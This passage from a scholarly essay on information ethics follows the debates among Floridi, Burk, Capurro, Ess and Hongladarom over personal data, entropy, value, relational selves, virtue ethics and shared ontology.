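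If people are their information, the court may have been wrong. Burk, a law professor, could not get an answer from information ethics. Floridi distinguishes data that constitute a person from data that merely describe what she does, but Burk found no clear line between them. Records of someone's purchases, for example, can add up to a portrait that reveals habits she didn't know she had. Existing law does not settle the matter either, because it works with four different ideas of where data come from:

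- Data exist in the world for anyone to find. Copyright law treats facts this way.
- Data come from the person they describe. European privacy law accordingly gives her control over them.
- Data come from the observer. American firms generally own the records they compile about their customers, and a photographer owns the copyright in a portrait.
- Data come from both together. Burk puts characters in online games here, because the player chooses among options that the game company designed.

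Burk thinks sports statistics also illustrate the fourth idea. A string of digits could be the measurements of someone's shelves until a sports page connects it with a player. He concludes that information ethics might bring some order to this area of law, but only once it has a theory of which information belongs to whom.

Floridi agreed that more work was necessary, but he doubted that anyone could settle the question completely. The European Parliament asked for an exact definition of hill and mountain farming in 2001, and there still wasn't one in 2008. Floridi expected a person to be harder to define, and was content to leave some cases to judges.

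He then proposed a criterion based on the mathematical idea of an inverse function. Squaring takes 3 to 9, and if we consider only non-negative numbers, the square root takes 9 back to 3. Similarly, data are personal if one can reason back from them to the person they came from. Fingerprints and DNA seem to meet this criterion. A vote does not, because a secret ballot is designed to prevent anyone from tracing the vote to the voter. Removing enough detail from data can therefore protect privacy by making it impossible to reason back to the person.

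Whether the test works depends on who else the data might describe. If we allow negative numbers, 9 could have come from 3 or from −3, so nobody can tell which number someone squared. Likewise, several players may have the same batting average, so one average doesn't identify anyone. A player's complete figures for a season probably do, at least for someone who has the league's records. The same figures can thus be personal for one reader and anonymous for another, which fits Burk's point about context. (In the fantasy games the question hardly arises, because the company used the players' names as well.)

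Floridi also gives two standards for how much information one has to recover. At first the data must identify the person's properties uniquely, but when he discusses the baseball statistics, "at least some information" about the source is enough. Nearly any data would meet the second standard. If nine in ten voters in a village chose the same candidate, we can learn something about each of them from the published result, even though the ballot was secret.

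Even the stricter standard doesn't answer Burk's question, because data can identify someone without being part of who she is. A passport number picks out one woman, but she is the same person when she renews it and gets a new number. Her religion may matter to her more than anything else, but she shares it with millions of people, so it doesn't identify her on its own. Burk had anticipated the problem by asking whether being unique and identifiable makes data constitutive. The test also leaves open who should control data that lead back to two people, as a portrait does to the sitter and the painter.

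Floridi ends with a folk tale in which a poor man holds his bread over a rich man's soup to catch the smell, and the rich man sues him for payment. The judge has the poor man throw a coin on the table and rules that its sound has paid for the smell. Floridi suggests that the American court could perhaps have held that the company violated the players' rights and then given them free access to its fantasy games. This solution is witty but hard to reconcile with the comparison to kidnapping. Ess was more impressed, and thought that the exchange with Burk had expanded information ethics in important ways.

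### Capurro, spam and non-being

Capurro follows the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who distinguished beings, the things that exist, from Being, what it is for anything to exist at all. Capurro uses "metaphysics" to mean treating one interpretation of Being as the truth about what things are. He thinks people today mostly understand things in digital terms, but he means this as a claim about the present age, not about reality. In his paper, Capurro read Floridi as claiming that reality itself is digital, and as making the infosphere a separate, immaterial world. Floridi replied that he holds neither view. His ontology consists of structures, which are relations, and a relation such as "being taller than" is neither digital nor analogue. His infosphere also includes the physical world.

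Capurro answered on his own website with a line-by-line rejoinder. He apologised for taking Floridi's ontology to be digital, but added that Floridi often gives that impression. The mistake was understandable, because in 2001 Floridi had described the infosphere to a UNESCO commission as a "non-natural" environment. Capurro did not withdraw the charge of metaphysics, however. He held that a theory that takes structures to be the essence of reality is still metaphysics, of an old kind close to Plato and Spinoza. Floridi could hardly deny that his position was metaphysical, since he had told Brey that it was.

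Capurro and Floridi made less progress on worth. Capurro holds that value is not a property of things. A diamond has value only because people use and exchange diamonds. People are "invaluable" because they do the valuing, a view he connects with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Floridi objected that if humans are things, and things have no value, then humans have no value. This objection misses the point because, as Capurro replied, he does not think humans are things.

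Floridi's better objection was that valuing something may mean recognising a worth it already has. He asked whether you would have no value if nobody valued you. Capurro dismissed this as a sophistry. He could have replied that a person whom everyone despises still values things herself, and so keeps her dignity. But that reply would not cover a rare moss that nobody cares about, which Floridi also wants to protect.

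Capurro did not see how anyone could follow Floridi's four norms, which tell people not to cause entropy and to prevent and remove it. Computers use energy and produce waste. In 2007 people sent nearly 97 billion emails a day, more than 40 billion of them spam that somebody had to delete. Memory and communication depend on selection, which means losing some information. We can't even prevent our own deaths. He thought that creating and losing information belong together, like breathing in and breathing out, and so can't be moral opposites.

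Floridi answered that Capurro had the wrong kind of entropy in mind. Floridi's norms are about entropy as non-being, the loss or impoverishment of informational objects. In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of disorder. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, it measures how uncertain a message is before it arrives, so a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a coin that always lands heads has none. Floridi's entropy and Shannon's can move in opposite directions. Overwriting a novel with zeros destroys it, which is entropy in Floridi's sense, but the resulting string of zeros has no Shannon entropy.

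Ess called this one of the most important exchanges in the issue, and welcomed the clarification as necessary and potentially very helpful. The clarification removes the objection that Floridi wants people to fight the laws of physics, but it doesn't resolve the problem of spam. Floridi says his norms don't conflict with deleting spam because they are not about Shannon's entropy. But deleting a message destroys an informational object, which is just what he means by entropy. He needs the answer he gave to Brey, that most things have only a minimal worth, which other claims easily override. It would then be consistent, if a little odd, to say that spam has a tiny claim to continued existence, which the recipient's time outweighs.

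In his rejoinder, Capurro still found the word "entropy" misleading because of its ties to science, and he thought it didn't help to tell readers that Floridi had explained it elsewhere. He also could not see the point of an ethics in which the loss of form in a black hole, an insult and a deleted email differ only in degree. He wanted information ethics to deal with the digital world.

Ess already doubted that anyone could bridge the gap between Capurro and Floridi, and he expected Hongladarom's comparison with Spinoza to widen it. The rejoinder supports his doubt, because Capurro withdrew his misreadings but still disagreed with Floridi about whether anything can have worth without someone to value it. This is awkward for Ess, since Capurro shares his interest in cultural difference. Ess's summary omits Capurro's closing call for an intercultural debate about information ethics without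 pressure to reach universal agreement. Capurro would probably see the lite ontology that Ess valued as another form of Western metaphysics.

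## Ess's later position and its tensions with Floridi

In 2009 Ess returned to Floridi's work in an article in *The Information Society*, "Floridi's Philosophy of Information and Information Ethics: Current Perspectives, Future Directions". He presented the revised theory as a philosophical naturalism, by which he meant a view that affirms the goodness of the material world. He combined it with ethical pluralism and expected it to incorporate discourse ethics. He also thought it challenged modern Western ideas of reality, the self and moral obligation.

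Floridi told Stahl that comparing information ethics with discourse ethics was enlightening and that more such work might prove fruitful, but he did not promise to merge them. Discourse ethics makes the validity of norms depend on agreement, whereas Floridi thinks a stone has its small worth whether or not anyone would agree. He could let people decide through free discussion how to apply his norms, but he could not let them decide that way whether the norms hold without giving up the foundation of his theory. His later suggestion that an ethics of communication could rest on information ethics is nearly the reverse of what Stahl had wanted.

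### From networked selves to virtue ethics

The challenge to the Western self became Ess's main subject. Ess (2010), in *Brave New Worlds?*, contrasts an "atomic" self, which is separate from others and self-governing, with a relational self, which consists largely of its relationships. He thought the internet was moving people in the West from the atomic self towards the relational one. Someone with several hundred Facebook friends is in touch with all of them in principle but deals with them one at a time. Ess called this the "smeared-out" self, loosely comparing it to a quantum particle that has many possible locations until somebody measures it.

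In Asia, Ess saw the opposite shift. Young people there were asking for individual privacy, and Hongladarom had worked out a Buddhist account of an "empirical self" that could have privacy and other democratic rights, even though the self is ultimately an illusion.

Ess concluded that a global information ethics should be a virtue ethics, which starts from the character and capacities people need to live well. Aristotle, Confucian and Buddhist thinkers, many indigenous traditions and some modern feminists and environmentalists all combine a relational view of the self with an interest in virtue. As the internet connects people from these traditions, they can bring their own versions of virtue ethics, so a global virtue ethics need not be brought to them from the West.

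Ess wanted virtue ethics to suit the new relational self, but also to protect what was valuable in the old autonomous one. He followed scholars such as Walter Ong in associating writing and print with critical thinking, and he feared that video, status updates and 140-character tweets would weaken it. The virtue ethicist Shannon Vallor had similarly argued that phones, by favouring whatever is quick and easy, keep people from learning patience and perseverance. Ess borrowed the media critic Neil Postman's contrast between George Orwell, who feared an oppressive state, and Aldous Huxley, who feared that people would come to love what oppressed them. Democracy needs citizens who can reflect and choose for themselves, and Ess thought they had to cultivate this ability.

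The history is the weaker part of this argument. Ess relies largely on correlations between media and forms of government, and his Asian examples suggest that the internet makes some people *less* relational. But his case for virtue ethics doesn't depend on his prediction about how the internet will change the self. Aristotelians, Confucians and Buddhists have plenty to discuss either way if they all try to train good judgment.

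A more serious difficulty is that people who learn to fill their roles well may also learn to obey. Ess took this up in *2021 Summer Issue Special* (Ess 2021), his introduction to four papers on his pluralism. One of them, by Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen, recommended that robot designers draw on Confucian role ethics. Ess replied with the example of Sophocles' Antigone, who has a duty as a sister to bury her brother but is the subject of a ruler who forbids it. He thinks an ethics of relationships must leave room for people to defy their roles, as campaigners for women's suffrage and civil rights did. So he never gave up the autonomous self, although he had credited Floridi's theory with challenging modern ideas of the self.

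Floridi has a small part in this later work. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Ess suggests that the spread of the internet may revive naturalism, which he considers close to virtue ethics in both East and West, and he credits Floridi especially with drawing this consequence. Ten years later, Ess thanks Floridi and two colleagues in Oxford for hosting a symposium and repeats Floridi's remark about modus vivendi pluralism, but cites none of his works. For virtue ethics he turns instead to Vallor and to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Ess also describes virtue ethics as increasingly central to the design of information technology, which he sees as one reason to keep resisting in the name of democracy.

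### The Onlife group

The two men worked together in the meantime. In 2012 the European Commission brought together thirteen scholars, including Ess and Thorseth, with Floridi as chair. Floridi explains in *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015) that the group adopted his word "onlife" for a life so connected that it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline. The group released a short manifesto in Brussels in February 2013 and later published it with commentaries and longer essays. Ess's chapter deals with the philosophical background of the relational self and with the future of democracy and equality.

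All the members endorsed the jointly written parts of the book, which describe a shift from stand-alone things and their properties to interactions, processes and networks. *The Onlife Manifesto* also calls for notions of distributed responsibility, and one of its policy proposals concerns the relational self. Ess and Floridi therefore agreed, at least in outline, that the modern picture of the individual as self-contained was inadequate.

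But they meant rather different things by this. Floridi's ontology consists entirely of relations, so a stone is as relational as a person. Ess is interested in relationships between people and, following the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, insists that another person is always irreducibly different from oneself.

Ess and Floridi also explained people's behaviour online in nearly opposite ways. Ess thought that young people revealed intimate details because relational selves feel less need for individual privacy. Floridi had explained similar behaviour as an attempt to be an individual. He argued that industry has accustomed us to identical objects, and that a driver who puts a sticker on her car is trying to distinguish it from thousands of others. People online are likewise surrounded by billions of similar profiles, so they post photographs and videos to distinguish themselves. On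 this view, they still value privacy, as capital that they can invest in an identity.

Neither gives much evidence for his explanation, and each may be right about some people. But the difference matters for privacy. If Ess is right, young people may not mind much if others learn about them, whereas if Floridi is right, they will want to decide for themselves what others learn and will object when a company decides for them.

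### Character and the moral patient

Floridi had considered virtue ethics before Ess turned to it. In a 2005 chapter on *homo poieticus*, the human being as maker, Floridi and Sanders argued that computer ethics could not rest on virtue ethics, although it should keep that tradition's interest in constructing something good. Virtue ethicists focus mainly on how a person forms her own character, but Floridi and Sanders wanted an ethics for people who also build the environment everyone lives in.

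In 2009 Floridi named eight traditions, from Platonism to Buddhism, as examples of those with which information ethics was in dialogue. He did not mention virtue ethics, but this omission proves little, because character is a major subject in both Stoicism and Buddhism, which are on the list. It is more informative that he accepted Bynum's description of his foundation as Platonic and Spinozan, in contrast to Wiener's more Aristotelian one. Ess takes both his pros hen structure and much of his account of practical wisdom from Aristotle.

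The difference shows in how they explain wrongdoing. Socrates held that people do wrong because they don't know better. Floridi reinterprets this to mean that people cause less evil when they manage information better. He applies this to the environment, citing 2008 forecasts that data centres' carbon emissions would quadruple by 2020, but that information technology would help eliminate about five times as much greenhouse gas as it produced. He concludes that some evil is unavoidable and that the task is to outweigh it with good.

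Aristotle objected to Socrates that people often know what is right and still fail to do it. Similarly, a company can have excellent figures on its emissions and ignore them, or cite savings made elsewhere to excuse its own waste. Better information helps only people who are disposed to act on it, which is why Ess treats phronesis as something people have to practise.

This points to a gap in Floridi's theory, though Ess does not raise it as an objection. Floridi calls the theory a "patient-oriented" ethics, in a description that Spinello quotes in a review in *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*. The theory is about what deserves respect, and Floridi says much less about how anyone becomes good at giving it. Suppose a librarian in a flood has time to save either a case of manuscripts or the only catalogue of the collection. Under Floridi's norms, losing either would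 be bad. To choose well, she needs experience, a sense of what her readers depend on, and the steadiness to decide quickly.

Phronesis could therefore fill the gap, and Floridi's theory could help virtue ethicists in return, since a person may be kind, brave and have excellent judgment about people, yet never consider how she affects a river or an archive. Ess's naturalism offers a way to join the two theories, because if the material world is good, then part of being virtuous is noticing this and responding to it well.

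Both men could draw on Asian sources to support such a combination, though they have used them for different purposes. In his reply to Brey, Floridi cited Buddhist, Hindu, Taoist and Shinto cultures as evidence that many people already value things that cannot feel. Ess looks to Buddhists and Confucians mainly for their views of the self and self-cultivation. A Buddhist might find it odd to separate the two concerns, since learning to respect other things is part of cultivating oneself.

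The combination works less well for Floridi's artificial agents. A program that changes its own rules can correct its errors, like the ship's pilot in Ess's account of practical wisdom. But a virtuous person has to care about the right things, and the program may not care about anything. Virtue is also of limited use when harm comes from many small contributions. Everyone involved in the 2008 collapse of United Airlines' share price could have been honest and conscientious. Better checks on automated trading would probably do more to prevent another such collapse than more virtuous traders would.

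Ess could reply that somebody has to design the checks. He points to guidelines for AI that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2019, which he regards as a development of virtue ethics. This reply is reasonable and fits Floridi's own insistence on the responsibilities of designers. But it makes the human agent's character a central concern again, which Floridi had hoped to move beyond.

### A shared ontology as common ground

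Ess and Floridi both want to avoid relativism without imposing one view on everybody. They appear to disagree about what people need to share.

Pros hen pluralism is supposed to work without common ground. In his 2020 article, Ess still distinguishes it from theories, such as Rawls's, that look for something both sides hold in exactly the same form.

Floridi's lite ontology, which Ess had praised in 2008, looks like such an identical element, because if everyone accepts the same thin account of what exists, that account is common ground. In 2020, Ess does not discuss this conflict.

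One way to resolve this tension is to treat the ontology as a description rather than a norm. People can agree on what information is and disagree about what to do with it, so Ess could accept common ground in description and reject it in ethics. This is consistent, but it makes the ontology less useful to him. He had called it a promising foundation for ethical pluralism, but agreeing on a description does not bring two cultures closer to agreeing on what is right.

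A better defence is that pros hen pluralism also needs something identical. In Aristotle's example, the apple and the appetite must relate to the same health, and a German and a Thai who interpret privacy differently must likewise be interpreting the same thing. Ess still relies on a shared element, though he has moved it from the practices to what they aim at. Floridi's ontology could then be useful, because if privacy depends on how far an environment resists the flow of information, the German and the Thai can at least check that they are talking about the same subject.

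But someone still has to write the shared description, and Ess's own examples show how this can go wrong. He reports that for the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples of Australia, culture is above all about the land and the places that traditional beliefs connect. The people of Kiribati in the Pacific rejected internet access altogether because the designers' assumptions about knowledge and reality conflicted with their own. An ontology of data and operations, which Floridi took from programming, might well strike them as another such assumption.

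Floridi could answer that people who hold land sacred are free to keep their own account of it and use the thin one only with outsiders. That seems fair as long as the choice is really theirs. They lose that choice once a land registry or software records only the thin version, because they then have to describe a sacred place as a set of coordinates to protect it.

By 2021 Ess had become more relaxed about common ground. He welcomed Hongladarom's proposal that the "one" consists of norms on which people in a globalised world happen to agree. He also welcomed a paper by Rockwell Clancy, who argued that China's social credit system and Western societies that value privacy and freedom are both responses to the problem of getting very large numbers of strangers to cooperate. Clancy added that this was not an ethical defence of the Chinese system. Ess wrote that these and other criticisms had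 helped to overcome limitations he had long been aware of. But a norm both sides accept, or a problem both sides have, is common ground in the ordinary sense. Having accepted these, Ess has less reason to object to a shared ontology merely because people share it.

Hongladarom writes that his reading of Ess has deep affinities with Floridi's ethics and with Bynum's, because all of them connect what people ought to do with what there is. But Floridi looks to the infosphere, Bynum to human nature, and Hongladarom to the goals and values that a society actually has. Hongladarom also has a narrower aim, which is to explain the "one" in Ess's pluralism rather than to offer a general ethical theory. Terravecchia, in *Lettura critica di L. Floridi, The Ethics of Information*, similarly distinguishes Floridi's ambition to rethink the great questions of ethics from work like Ess's.

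Floridi wants to preserve and enrich informational objects, and he thinks that privacy depends on obstacles to the flow of information. So Hongladarom is not quite right to summarize him as holding that, other things being equal, it is good for a large amount of information to flow freely.

Hongladarom and Floridi still differ. Hongladarom imagines a machine that returns Europe to the Middle Ages and replaces everybody's liberal beliefs with feudal ones. He concedes that a universal right to privacy is contingent in this sense, although he finds such a reversal hard to imagine. Floridi could not concede this, because he regards the right as inalienable and thinks that things have worth whatever people believe. His view therefore gives a lone dissenter in the feudal world grounds for claiming privacy, even though her society has no norm she could appeal to. Hongladarom's advantage is that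 he relies on the norms a society accepts, which anyone can check, whereas Floridi's claim that being is good cannot be checked in the same way.

In his response, Ess agreed that his pluralism overlaps with both Floridi's and Bynum's theories, but for a different reason. He mentioned first that pluralism goes "hand-in-hand" with virtue ethics. That fits Bynum, who starts from Aristotle as Ess does. It fits Floridi much less well, because he and Sanders had declined to build on virtue ethics, and the affinity Hongladarom found with Floridi was metaphysical.
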